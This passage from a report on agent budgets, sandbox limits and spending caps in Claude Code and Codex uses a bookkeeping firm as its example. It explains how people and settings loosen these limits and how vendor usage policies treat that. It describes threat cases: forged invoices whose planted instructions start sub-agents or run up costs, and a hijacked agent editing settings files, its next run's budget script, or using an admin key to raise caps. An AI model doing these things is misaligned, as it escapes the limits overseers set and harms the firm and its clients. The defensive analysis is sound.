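At the other extreme, the firm might ask an agent to search ten years of archived correspondence for missing receipts. If the agent reads 100 million tokens at the same price, the job costs $300 without changing any data. A monitor that ranked runs by cost would put this harmless search at the top and the deletion near the bottom.

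The damage depends on what the agent can reach and whether the firm can undo the action. A run that costs six cents might delete files, which is a minor nuisance if there is a snapshot from that morning, or send a fraudster a payment that the firm may be unable to recover. A firm that wants early warning of harm should therefore watch for particular actions, such as deletions, payments and connections to new sites, and use spending figures mainly to find waste.

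### Loops, mass actions and attacks on the bill

A budget works well when the harm grows with the number of model calls. The simplest case is an agent that keeps trying to parse a bank statement and failing. Suppose the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each attempt adds 2,000 more. Without caching, and ignoring the cost of output, the input for $n$ attempts at $3 per million tokens costs

$$C(n) = 0.003n^2 + 0.027n \text{ dollars}$$

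The agent can complete 77 attempts for $20. If nobody stops it, 400 attempts cost about $491. Caching would lower these amounts considerably, but a loop that runs all weekend can still be expensive. AWS therefore recommends limiting the length of the conversation as well as total spending. In this example, 400 attempts would cost $12 if the conversation stayed at 10,000 tokens.

Most of the evidence that such loops occur comes from users' reports, such as those Khan collected. AWS rates the risk of operating without cost controls as high, but gives no measurements of how often agents run out of control or how much money its limits save. Ozmen and Avilla each confirmed in trials with very small budgets that a budget stops a run, although they tested ordinary tasks rather than runaways.

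A budget gives weaker protection against mass actions. Suppose the agent wrongly decides to send a payment reminder to all 200 of the firm's clients. If it sends each message with a separate six-cent call, the mistake costs about $12 and fits within the budget. A $3 budget would have stopped it after roughly 50 messages. But the agent could instead write a short script that sends all 200 in one step, and no workable budget would stop that. A mail server limit of, say, ten messages an hour would work in both cases.

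The run budget is most clearly useful against attacks meant to run up the firm's bill. A forged invoice could contain instructions to read every page of an enormous document or to start as many sub-agents as possible. With the budget, each invoice costs the firm about $20, plus the overshoot. But 50 invoices that each start their own run would cost about $1,000, so the firm also needs a spending cap across runs.

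An attacker can exploit that cap by using up the firm's monthly allowance, which stops all its other reconciliations until someone raises the cap. The firm could give invoices from unknown senders a small allowance of their own, so that an attack through them doesn't affect the rest of the month's work.

### What $20 buys as prices fall

A budget in dollars also changes its meaning over time. If the price of a given amount of work falls by a factor of $f$ each year, a budget $B$ buys after $t$ years what

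$$B \times f^t$$

would have bought at the start. At a fivefold yearly fall, $20 buys what $100 bought a year before, and after two years it buys what $500 once did. To allow the same amount of work, the firm would have to cut its budget to $4 after one year and to 80 cents after two.

The fivefold figure comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, by multiplying the tokens that each model used by the lowest price on offer. They then fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

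$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon$$

The logit stretches out differences between scores near 0% or near 100%, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the price the equation leaves unexplained. The important term is $\beta_2$, which measures how the price changes over time for the same score. For models that offered the best combination of price and score, the price fell five- to tenfold a year on science and mathematics tests.

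These rates may not apply to the bookkeeping firm. The fall in price nearly halved when Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value. It also depended on the level of ability, ranging on the science test from 31-fold a year for the highest scores to 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their software engineering benchmark is closest to an agent's work, but it supplied only 21 data points, so that estimate is very uncertain.

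Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports a faster fall in cost, 13-fold a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the estimate follows the cheapest model able to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks. In one example, the cost of a science question fell from $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in less than 18 months. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the fall slows from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% a quarter two years later. The slower rate is still a little under fivefold a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that real customers save less, since they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

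Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token fell much more slowly. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a model already on sale fell by about 7% a year on average. Adjusted for the rising ability of newer models, the price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), though it did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

| What the customer buys | Price change in a year | What $20 now buys would have cost a year earlier |
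|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the same model (Zhu) | Falls 7% | About $21.50 |
| Tokens at constant ability (Zhu) | Falls 40% | About $33 |
| A benchmark run at a constant score (Gundlach and colleagues) | Falls 5- to 10-fold | $100 to $200 |
| The same score from the cheapest model (Epoch AI) | Falls 13-fold | $260 |
| A benchmark run on the newest frontier models (Gundlach and colleagues) | Rises 3- to 18-fold | $1.10 to $6.70 |

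The last row shows the opposite trend because the newest models are often larger and write more tokens before they answer. If a firm always switches to the most capable model, its $20 budget may become too small, so that runs stop before they finish.

The firm pays for completed reconciliations, so the price per completed task would be the most useful figure. Zhu tried to measure it but could not tell whether it was rising or falling, mainly because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. One of his estimates allows for anything from a fall of almost half to a fourfold rise in a year. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result given in the first version of his paper. His data therefore neither confirm nor contradict the fivefold fall, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's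 estimate.

Averages can also hide sudden changes. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July, every dollar budget for that model immediately bought five times as much. For the loop described above, a cut of that size raises the number of attempts that $20 allows from 77 to 178. The increase is less than fivefold because each attempt makes the next one more expensive. For short, separate tasks, such as messages to clients, the number rises fivefold.

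The firm can measure its cost per run by repeating a few old reconciliations whenever it changes models or the vendor changes its prices. If a typical run costs $3, a $20 budget allows nearly seven times the normal work. If the cost falls to 60 cents, the same budget allows 33 times the normal work, and the firm would have to lower it to $4 to restore the original margin. A limit on steps or tool calls doesn't loosen when prices fall, so the firm should set one alongside the dollar budget.

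## Who can loosen the limits and how much effort it takes

A price cut can loosen a dollar budget without anyone changing a setting. People can loosen both limits much further, sometimes in seconds. For example, the bookkeeper could copy client B's ledger into /work/client-a, and the agent could then read and edit the copy even though the directory limit hadn't changed.

### The parties on the customer's side

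"The customer" covers several parties with different powers. The administrator manages the firm's account with the vendor, its computers, or both. The developer is the person who starts the agent, in this firm the bookkeeper. The agent acts for the developer and can request more access.

The project's own settings files also matter because the harness reads them from the working folder. A colleague or a stranger may have written them, since a client can send an archive that contains a settings file. Anthropic explained in August 2026 where each kind of settings applies. A developer's user settings apply to every project on that person's computer. A project's settings apply only to that project, but they travel with any shared copy that includes them. Managed settings apply to every project on every computer to which the administrator deploys them.

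The table shows what each party can change in Claude Code and Codex.

| Party | Directory limit | Run budget | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Can require the sandbox and lock some of its settings | Can put it in a script that others can't edit | Sets and raises it |
| Developer | Chooses the folder and, within the administrator's locks, widens access | Chooses the amount or leaves it out | Can request an increase |
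| Project's settings files | In Claude Code, can add writable folders and exempt commands unless the administrator requires the sandbox | Only if the folder also holds the script that starts the run | No control |
| Agent | Can request access outside the sandbox | Only if it can edit the script that starts the run | Only if it can use an administrator's key |

### Four levels of effort

The ways to loosen a limit fall into four levels:

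1. Choosing a documented option takes seconds and usually lasts for one session.
2. Editing one's own settings takes a few minutes and lasts until someone reverses the edit.
3. Overriding an administrator's restriction takes a deliberate attempt to defeat a rule, and on a well-managed computer it also takes administrator rights.
4. Altering the harness takes programming skill. Running the model without the harness takes another program and a credential that the vendor accepts.

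The first level needs no technical knowledge. In Claude Code, the bookkeeper can add a second writable folder when starting the agent. In Codex, one command switches modes during a session, and one launch option turns off both the sandbox and the approval requests. OpenAI labels that option "not recommended" in its guide of 7 June 2026. By default, full access also switches the agent's web search from stored pages to live ones. A bookkeeper who turns it on only to open one more folder therefore exposes the agent to more text from strangers.

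Some one-click choices become permanent settings. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs access to a new website, the bookkeeper can answer "Yes, and don't ask again." Claude Code normally saves this answer for the current project, but if the administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code saves it in the user settings, where it applies to every project.

At the second level, the developer writes the exception into a settings file. In Claude Code, the developer can add extra writable paths or use excludedCommands to list commands that run outside the sandbox. A developer may add either exception as a quick fix for a failing tool and then forget about it, while the agent keeps the access.

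### What an administrator can lock in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* (version of 31 August 2026) gives managed settings priority over everything a developer or project can set. A lower-level value overrides a managed one only in a few cases, and only if it is stricter. Programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK also load the managed settings.

An administrator needs three settings for the directory limit. The first turns the sandbox on, and the second, failIfUnavailable, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. The third, allowUnsandboxedCommands, when set to false, stops the agent from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so failIfUnavailable makes Claude Code unusable there. Anthropic therefore suggests leaving those computers out of the policy or moving their users to WSL2 or a container.

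These three settings are switches, so the managed value replaces the developer's. For lists, Claude Code combines the entries from all the settings files. If the administrator lists /work/client-a as a writable path and the bookkeeper adds /work, the agent can write to every client's folder.

Administrators can restrict who adds to some of these lists. One lock makes Claude Code accept exceptions to its reading restrictions only from managed settings, and another does the same for permitted websites. As of 21 October 2026, Anthropic had no such lock for extra writable paths or for excludedCommands. An administrator can therefore force the bookkeeper to use the sandbox but cannot prevent additions to the sandbox's writable paths.

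The administrator can narrow this gap by blocking sandboxed commands from writing to the other clients' folders. The bookkeeper's settings can't remove this block, but it doesn't apply to exempted commands, which run outside the sandbox. The administrator can also turn off the mode that skips permission prompts and make Claude Code ignore the bookkeeper's own permission rules. An exempted command that changes something would then normally need approval, but in manual mode the bookkeeper who exempted the command also approves it.

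An administrator can also loosen the policy by accident. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* (version of 24 November 2026) describes how an organisation's owners can set a policy in the claude.ai console, which delivers it to each computer. If a computer already has a policy file, Claude Code by default uses the console's version and ignores most of the file. An owner who adds one unrelated setting in the console could therefore switch off a sandbox requirement set in the file. The /status command shows which source is in force and, in recent versions, which sources Claude Code skipped.

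Locking the limits can also block legitimate work. Claude Cowork runs on Claude Code and uses permission rules to give the agent access to folders. If the device's policy accepts only managed rules, Claude Code discards Cowork's rules, and the agent can't save files until the administrator adds a rule for those folders. The device policy doesn't apply to Cowork's remote sessions, which run on Anthropic's machines, and Cowork never fetches the settings from the claude.ai console.

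### The retry outside the sandbox

The agent itself can start the process of loosening the directory limit by asking to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. For example, if the sandbox stops compare.py from saving a file in /work/client-b, the agent can ask to run the script again outside the sandbox.

In an interactive terminal session, the permission mode determines who approves the retry. In manual mode, the bookkeeper sees a prompt with "unsandboxed" in its title. In auto mode, a second model reviews the command. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the command runs, and in dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses it.

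An ordinary permission rule can remove the prompt. The firm wrote a rule allowing Python scripts so that the bookkeeper wouldn't have to approve each comparison. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. The script can therefore fail inside the sandbox, restart outside it with the bookkeeper's full access, and change client B's folder without anyone approving that step.

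The firm can add a rule that triggers a prompt before every retry, and this rule takes precedence over the one for Python. Turning retries off is safer, because people tend to read repeated prompts less carefully. The bookkeeper can turn them off alone by setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false. From version 2.1.285, a project's settings can't override this. Exempted commands still run outside the sandbox.

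### Settings files inside the working folder

Claude Code has a setting that turns off filesystem isolation, the part of the sandbox that restricts file access, while leaving the network restrictions on. It accepts this setting from the developer's user settings, a launch option or managed settings, but never from a project's files, because a hostile project could otherwise remove the file restrictions on the agent that opens it. If the administrator's policy contains any filesystem restrictions for the sandbox, only managed settings can turn the isolation off.

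Project files can still loosen the sandbox in smaller ways, such as by adding writable paths or exempting commands. Claude Code ignores these entries once the sandbox is in a state Anthropic calls "admin-required", which begins when, for example, managed settings turn off the retry. This protection also dates from version 2.1.285, and in the three versions before that it covered only exempted commands. Separately, Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that rules in a shared project file that allow tool calls take effect only after the developer marks the folder as trusted. The bookkeeper should look for a hidden .claude folder before trusting an archive from a client.

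The agent could cause the same problem by writing a settings file itself. Claude Code applies changes to the sandbox's path lists during a session, so a hijacked script that could edit the right settings file might add a writable path and use it in the next command. It could also add a hook, which would run outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's settings in the working folder and the folders above it.

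The protection also has to cover files that don't exist yet. On Linux, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file where a missing settings file would be while a sandboxed command runs, so the command can't create one. If a crash leaves this placeholder behind, the bookkeeper may later be unable to save a permission choice in that project. Deleting the placeholder fixes the problem.

According to OpenAI's guide of 7 June 2026, Codex keeps the .codex and .agents folders in the workspace and their contents read-only if the folders already exist. A cautious firm could therefore create them before the first run.

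Neither product detects which of the firm's own files act as settings. Suppose the script that starts each reconciliation with a budget of $20 is stored in /work/client-a. The agent can't change the budget of the current run, but it could edit the script so that the next run starts with $200. The firm should keep that script, and any list of permitted folders the script reads, where the agent can't write.

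### How an administrator restricts Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (version of 6 June 2026) distinguishes requirements, which restrict which settings users can choose, from managed defaults, which only set the starting value. If the administrator makes read-only mode the default, the bookkeeper can switch to another mode during the session, and Codex returns to read-only at the next start.

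To keep the agent in a sandbox, the administrator lists the permitted modes in a file called requirements.toml:

`allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]`

If the bookkeeper then asks for full access, Codex switches to a permitted mode and displays a notice. With Codex's newer permission profiles, the administrator instead lists the permitted profiles, and Codex refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions (OpenAI, version of 2 July 2026).

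Restricting the mode doesn't set the size of the workspace, because Codex accepts extra writable folders as a separate setting. The June guide doesn't name that setting among those that requirements can constrain. Claude Code's documentation treats limits on reading as a matter of lists, whereas in Codex, according to the guide, an administrator can name files and folders that the agent may not read, and users can't weaken the rule. On native Windows, however, this rule applies only to Codex's file tools, so a Python script could still read client B's ledger.

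Requirements can differ between groups of staff. If the bookkeeper belongs to two groups, Codex applies the first matching policy and ignores the second. An administrator who put the sandbox rule in one policy and the approval rule in the other would enforce only one of them for the bookkeeper.

These rules can also fail to load. Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers when a user signs in on a Business or Enterprise plan. If the fetch fails and the computer has no valid stored copy, Codex runs without them. A requirements file kept on the computer does not depend on the network.

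### Overriding the administrator or replacing the harness

The strength of an administrator's restriction depends on where it is stored. Anthropic calls the settings from its console "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because the program that enforces them runs on the user's computer. On a computer that the firm doesn't manage, a user can get round them without administrator rights. The third level of effort may then take little more work than the second, although the user must knowingly break the firm's rule.

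A policy stored in a protected system folder is harder to change because the operating system blocks ordinary users from editing it. Snowflake, a data-storage company, stores the policy for its agent CoCo this way, according to its *Managed settings (organization policy)* (version of 17 June 2026). But a user with administrator rights on the computer can edit the file, so the firm should give the bookkeeper an ordinary account and use device-management software to restore the policy regularly.

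By default, Claude Code also continues if it can't fetch the console's settings. It uses its last stored copy, or runs without those settings if the computer has never received one. An administrator can require a fresh copy at every start, but then nobody can start Claude Code when Anthropic's server is unreachable. Anthropic can impose a similar requirement on organisations with Team and Enterprise plans.

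Managed settings apply only to the program that reads them. Claude Code's directory limit and run budget don't apply when someone calls the same model from another program, and a modified harness could leave them out. The vendor's terms may or may not allow this, but no setting inside the original harness can prevent it.

The administrator can still limit the replacement program's access. If the bookkeeper's account on the computer can't open client B's folder, an agent that runs under that account can't either, whichever harness it uses. A spending cap on the vendor's servers also holds as long as the program uses the firm's account. OpenAI (2026) says it requires its own staff to sign in to Codex through its ChatGPT workspace so that their use stays under its controls. These controls don't cover a bookkeeper who pays for a personal account and uses it on a personal computer, so the firm's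 best protection is to keep its clients' files off that computer.

### Who can raise a budget or a cap

A run budget limits the agent but not the person who sets it. If the agent stops at $20, the bookkeeper can start another run with $100 or leave the budget option out. The budget is still useful because a confused or hijacked model can't raise it by requesting more, since the harness or the vendor's server does the counting.

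To bind the bookkeeper as well, the administrator has to control how the run starts. The firm could run its reconciliations from a scheduler on a server where the bookkeeper can submit jobs but can't edit the command. Managed settings in Claude Code can also set variables for numeric limits and budgets without the user's approval. The administrator should check that the chosen variable limits dollars per run and not, for instance, the length of a reply.

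An account cap applies to everyone who doesn't have permission to raise it. The table draws on OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans* and Anthropic's guide to extra usage on Team plans.

| Cap | Version read | Who can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| User limit for ChatGPT and Codex, Enterprise plan | 29 November 2026 | Owners, administrators, and group managers with spending rights |
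| Workspace cap for ChatGPT and Codex, Enterprise plan | 29 November 2026 | Owners and administrators |
| Group limit, Claude Enterprise | 9 July 2026 | Owners, and custom roles that can manage billing |
| Organisation limit, Claude Team | 17 May 2026 | Owners |

At OpenAI, members can request a higher limit from within ChatGPT or Codex by default. The approver can grant the increase until the end of the usage period or permanently. A permanent increase stays until someone removes it, so it can be forgotten. Raising one person's limit doesn't raise the workspace cap, which still limits the firm's spending if a manager approves too many requests. But an owner has to set that cap first, because OpenAI doesn't by default limit what a workspace spends beyond its prepaid credits.

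Adding a user to a group can raise their limit without anyone editing the limit itself. If a user belongs to several groups, OpenAI applies the highest group limit, unless the user has an individual one. If the bookkeeping group has 2,000 credits per person and the software group has 6,000, adding a bookkeeper to the software group triples their allowance. The person who manages groups therefore needs almost as much trust as the person who manages spending.

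Anthropic also designed its tools to make increases easy. According to its *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* (August 2026), administrators receive alerts at 75% and 90% of an organisation's limit, so they have time to raise the limit before it interrupts anyone. They can also automate the review of members' requests. If a script approved every request, the cap would serve only as a notification. A better script would approve small increases and send large ones to a person. Anthropic's training course recommends individual exceptions for specific cases, such as an analyst with one heavy job a month, and a separate group when there are many exceptions.

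Some spending doesn't count towards a person's limit. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* (version of 21 May 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, which lets staff use Claude in the messaging service Slack. Work in a shared channel draws on the organisation's balance, so user and group limits don't restrict it. The administrator has to set a separate limit for Claude Tag.

Both vendors let programs change limits using an administrator's key. For Claude Enterprise, the Primary Owner has to create this key, according to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* (version of 2 June 2026). A hijacked agent could raise the firm's caps if it has network access and can read a file containing a key with the right to change limits. The agent never needs this key to do its work, so the firm should store it on another computer.

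In a very small firm, the owner may be the account administrator, the computer's administrator and the bookkeeper, and can then remove any limit these products set. The owner could still ask the bank or a business partner to control the payment card, which would limit total spending from outside the vendor's system.

### When the customer hosts the sandbox

Anthropic normally runs both the Managed Agents loop and the sandbox where the agent's tools run. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (version of 6 November 2026) describes an alternative, still in public beta, in which the loop stays on Anthropic's servers and the tools run on the customer's machines or with a hosting company such as Cloudflare or Modal.

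This moves control of the directory limit to the customer. The firm's administrator decides which folders the sandbox contains, which sites it can reach and how much computing power it has. If the administrator makes all of /work available, the agent can reach every client's folder, and Anthropic's servers have no separate file boundary to stop it. The bookkeeper can't widen access by changing a setting on their own laptop, provided they have no rights on the machine that hosts the sandbox.

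Anthropic still counts model spending, because its servers make the model calls. Someone who controls the sandbox can give the agent more files or a faster processor, but can't raise the session's model budget from there. The firm now pays for computing directly or through a hosting company, so it needs a separate limit on those costs, such as a maximum running time for each sandbox.

Anthropic says that files and repositories stay inside the customer's perimeter. But the contents of files the agent reads go to the model on Anthropic's servers, as they do with a local agent.

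Customers can also host Claude Code sessions on their own servers. By default, such a session reads the managed settings file in the system image it starts from only if the console delivers no policy. When sessions read this file, whoever builds the image can change the limits for all of them, so the firm should restrict and review changes to the image as carefully as changes to the policy.

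## When loosening a limit breaks a usage policy

A customer who loosens a directory limit or run budget through the product's own settings almost certainly doesn't break the vendor's usage policy. Opening extra accounts to escape the vendor's limits is more likely to break it, as is connecting with a modified client that identifies itself as the original. An employee who bypasses an administrator's lock breaks the employer's rules and may also break the vendor's policy.

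Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies have no clause about sandboxes, folders or run budgets, so these answers rest on general clauses. OpenAI also sends most disputes to arbitration, which rarely produces public rulings, so firms have little guidance beyond the wording of the policies.

### Anthropic's ban on bypassing restrictions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (copy of 26 November 2026) applies to everyone who sends input to the company's products, including people who use Claude Code at work. Users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails established within our products" without Anthropic's prior authorization. The clause's two examples are bypassing the sign-up or log-in process and instructing the model to produce harmful output.

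The copy has no printed date, but it contains a ban on needless cruelty towards Claude that Anthropic announced on 8 October 2026. That revision took effect on 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note on the changes by the law firm Marks & Clerk.

An earlier version of the clause was much narrower. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from 6 June that year, prohibited bypassing restrictions only "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". A bookkeeper who turned off a sandbox to get invoices reconciled couldn't have broken that rule, because they had no harmful purpose. The current version gives harmful output only as an example. Anthropic also revised the policy in September 2025, but its summary of that revision, *Usage policy update* (2025), doesn't mention the clause. The wider wording may therefore date from either revision.

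The clause's current scope depends on whose restrictions it protects. On a wide reading, it covers every restriction in a Claude product. The sandbox is part of Claude Code and restricts the agent, so anyone who deliberately bypasses it would need Anthropic's permission. On a narrow reading, it covers only the restrictions that Anthropic imposes on its customers, such as the log-in process and the model's refusals.

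The narrow reading is more convincing. Both of the clause's examples concern Anthropic's own restrictions. The wide reading also has an absurd result. Only Anthropic can give authorization under the clause, so a firm that required the sandbox and later exempted one command would have to ask Anthropic first, even though Anthropic publishes instructions for making such exemptions. Still, Anthropic removed the words that would have settled the question, and a cautious firm shouldn't assume the removal was accidental.

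Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of forbidden conduct by agents, including managing several accounts to get around a platform's safeguards, running commands that try to gain higher privileges, and using stored credentials to enter another person's account. Anthropic says the list is incomplete, and none of its examples concerns a sandbox, a working folder or a budget.

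A separate rule may matter more to the bookkeeping firm. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with the policy, including when they act through tools and connected systems. Unlike the bypass clause, this rule doesn't mention intention. If the bookkeeper turns off the sandbox for convenience, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make the agent break into a supplier's computer. Turning off the sandbox probably wouldn't violate the policy, but the break-in would, and the firm would be responsible for it. So the limits help a firm comply with the policy even though the policy doesn't require them.

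### OpenAI's clauses on protective measures and usage limits

Under OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers (copy of June 2025), customers may not interfere with or disrupt the services. OpenAI counts it as interference to "circumvent any rate limits or restrictions or bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The next clause prohibits customers from getting around "Usage Limits" or configuring the services to avoid them.

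Neither restriction appears in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the previous contract. A forum post, *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, dates the replacement to 31 May 2025.

OpenAI has since updated the agreement, but both clauses are very probably still in force for businesses. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records a version effective 1 January 2026, and the document still had that date when last captured on 21 October (ConductAtlas, *OpenAI Business Terms*, 2026). The clause on usage limits had the same wording in July (ConductAtlas, *Prohibition on circumventing Usage Limits*, 2026). For the clause on protective measures, the best recent evidence is the version for US government customers, approved on 30 April 2026, which contains both restrictions word for word. OpenAI's terms for individual plans, effective 1 January 2026, also ban bypassing protective measures.

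It is debatable whether the Codex sandbox counts as a protective measure. OpenAI's definition of its services includes "associated software", which plausibly covers Codex. But the clause concerns protective measures "for the Services", and the sandbox mainly protects the customer's files. The ban is also part of a clause about interfering with or disrupting the services, and a bookkeeper who lets an agent write to a second folder isn't doing that.

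OpenAI defines usage limits as the limits on a customer's use that the order form or documentation describes, such as the number of users, messages or tokens. The natural reading excludes a spending limit that the customer set, because the documentation explains how to set one but doesn't fix the amount. A broader reading could include it, since the documentation does explain the feature.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, come closest to requiring limits. A section on "dots and related agentic features" makes the customer responsible for the agent's actions and for oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including "setting clear instructions and appropriate limits". ConductAtlas (2026) dates these duties to a change of 30 September and describes dots as autonomous agents. OpenAI doesn't define an appropriate limit or state whether Codex is a related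 feature. The separate section on Codex covers only the licensing of generated code.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards". The word "our" suggests that this covers only OpenAI's safeguards, and a folder limit that the bookkeeping firm chose is the firm's own. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* lists the changes in that revision, and safeguards aren't among them.

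### Equipment has a rule that files and spending lack

No vendor's published usage policy appears to mention a sandbox, a nominated directory or a budget for a single run. The wording also differs too much between vendors for conclusions about one policy to apply to another. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

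The software company Atlassian has a clause much like OpenAI's. In the excerpt ConductAtlas quotes, Atlassian forbids customers to circumvent "Product usage limits". ConductAtlas counts this type of clause on 282 of 352 platforms, but that figure exaggerates how common the rule is, because its other examples include a ban on posting telephone numbers on Tinder, the dating service.

Anthropic regulates limits for equipment that could injure someone. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the company as saying it added these controls in the November revision. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could, for example, move among people, strike someone or release dangerous chemicals. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if its connection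 to Anthropic's services fails.

The policy then requires operating limits such as speed, force, temperature or operating area to be "enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output". The same distinction separates a sandbox from an instruction in a prompt. A factory violates the policy if it relies only on an instruction telling Claude to keep a robot arm within two metres, whereas the bookkeeping firm breaks no rule by relying only on an instruction to stay in /work/client-a.

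Even for equipment, the factory, not Anthropic, sets limits such as how far the arm may reach. The rule covers only what enforces them. Anthropic could write a similar rule for files, requiring any directory limit on confidential papers to hold regardless of what the model produces. It hasn't done so and doesn't explain why. The risk of physical injury is an obvious reason to treat equipment more strictly, though a payment to a fraudster can be as hard to reverse as many machinery accidents.

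Both vendors require human review for some office work. If client A is a private individual and the agent prepares their tax return, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review it before the client relies on it. The client must also know that AI helped produce it. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes steps in areas such as finance without human review. A firm can meet all of these conditions with the sandbox off and no budget set.

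### Five cases under two sets of rules

The vendor's policy and the employer's rules often give different answers about the same act.

| What the person does | Vendor's policy | Employer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a documented full-access mode | Almost certainly no breach of the bypass clauses | Breach if the employer forbids the mode |
| Raises a budget that the customer set | No breach | Breach if the person had no right to raise it |
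| Gets round the employer's lock | Unclear, and more likely a breach if the agent helps | Breach |
| Spreads work over several accounts to escape a vendor's limit | Breach at OpenAI, probable breach at Anthropic | No breach if the employer ordered it |
| Removes the sandbox from a modified client | Depends on the licence, the log-in and how the client identifies itself | Breach if the employer requires the original |

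### Using a documented full-access mode

Suppose the bookkeeper starts Codex with the option that turns off both the sandbox and approval requests. Someone could argue that this is a breach because OpenAI's ban on bypassing protective measures is broadly worded and OpenAI labels this option "not recommended".

The argument that using full access does not breach the usage policy is much stronger than the argument that it does. OpenAI built the option, documented it and made it available to ordinary customers. It also recommends full access inside some Docker containers. The same reasoning applies to Claude Code's mode for skipping permission prompts, since Anthropic supplies that mode and can hardly treat its use as an unauthorized bypass.

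If OpenAI's duty to set appropriate limits extends to Codex, the bookkeeper could still fall short of it. Full access would be easy to defend inside a container that holds only copies of client A's papers, but harder to defend on the computer that holds every client's papers and the bank password, when the job involves reading invoices from strangers.

The vendor's permission doesn't override the employer's rules. If the firm's handbook forbids full access but the administrator never locked that mode, the bookkeeper who chooses it breaks the firm's rule, even though the vendor allows it.

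### Raising one's own budget

The customer chose to have a run budget and decided how large to make it, so the bookkeeper's raising it from $20 to $100 would be a breach only if the budget still counted as a restriction that the vendor established. A vendor also has no obvious reason to object to a customer spending more, as long as the customer pays. Anthropic does prohibit unauthorized payment methods and evading payment.

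OpenAI sets some ceilings itself rather than leaving them to the firm, and these fit OpenAI's definition of usage limits. The firm can ask OpenAI to raise one, but bypassing it would break the agreement.

A bookkeeper who is allowed to spend $20 and spends $100 has broken the employer's rule. The firm still has to pay OpenAI, because OpenAI holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account.

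### Getting round the employer's lock

If the administrator has required the sandbox and the bookkeeper removes that requirement from the policy file, the bookkeeper has broken the employer's rules, whether or not the vendor objects.

Anthropic's bypass clause would apply on the wide reading, because the lock is a feature of Claude Code. A better fit is the clause that prohibits using Anthropic's products to bypass security controls without authorization, which lists endpoint protection (software that guards staff computers) among its examples. If the bookkeeper asks Claude to find a way past the lock, Claude is being used to bypass it without authorization from the firm, which owns the computer. No Anthropic product does the bypassing if the bookkeeper changes the file by hand in a text editor.

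The bookkeeper could reply that the lock isn't a security control. Anthropic says its console settings are not a security boundary. That defence is weaker if the operating system protects the policy file, because the bookkeeper also has to bypass the computer's access rules.

OpenAI's ban on circumventing "our safeguards" doesn't clearly cover a restriction set by an employer. Its ban on compromising another person's system could apply if the bookkeeper used Codex to gain administrator rights on the firm's computer.

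The vendor may hold the firm responsible for what the bookkeeper did against the firm's wishes. Marks & Clerk warn that a business offering a chatbot built on Claude may be at risk from its users' conduct, and OpenAI's account clause creates a similar risk for employers. A written rule against evading the lock would at least help the firm show that it didn't permit the evasion. If the bookkeeper used a personal account, OpenAI's terms for individuals would bind the bookkeeper directly.

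### Spreading work over several accounts

Suppose OpenAI limits how many tokens the firm can use per minute, and the owner opens three more accounts to run four times as many reconciliations at once. This is the clearest breach of the five, because OpenAI prohibits both circumventing usage limits and configuring the services to avoid them. It is a breach even if each account stays within its own limit.

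A customer can have several accounts for reasons other than avoiding a limit. For example, if an affiliated company wants to buy separately, OpenAI's agreement provides for a separate order form and workspace. Whether extra accounts are allowed depends on their purpose and OpenAI's consent, so a firm that needs a higher limit should ask for one instead of opening accounts to avoid the existing limit.

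Anthropic's wording has become stricter too. Its 2024 policy gave creating several accounts to get round product guardrails as an example of "malicious activity". The 2026 policy lists this separately from malicious activity, so a customer with a harmless purpose can now break the rule. The bypass clause also covers "restrictions", which include limits that Anthropic imposes on customers, even on the narrow reading. It therefore covers a limit on tokens per minute, even if an owner argues that the limit is a commercial measure and that guardrails are safety measures.

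In this case, the firm breaks its contract even if the bookkeeper who opens the accounts is following the owner's orders exactly.

### Removing the sandbox from a modified client

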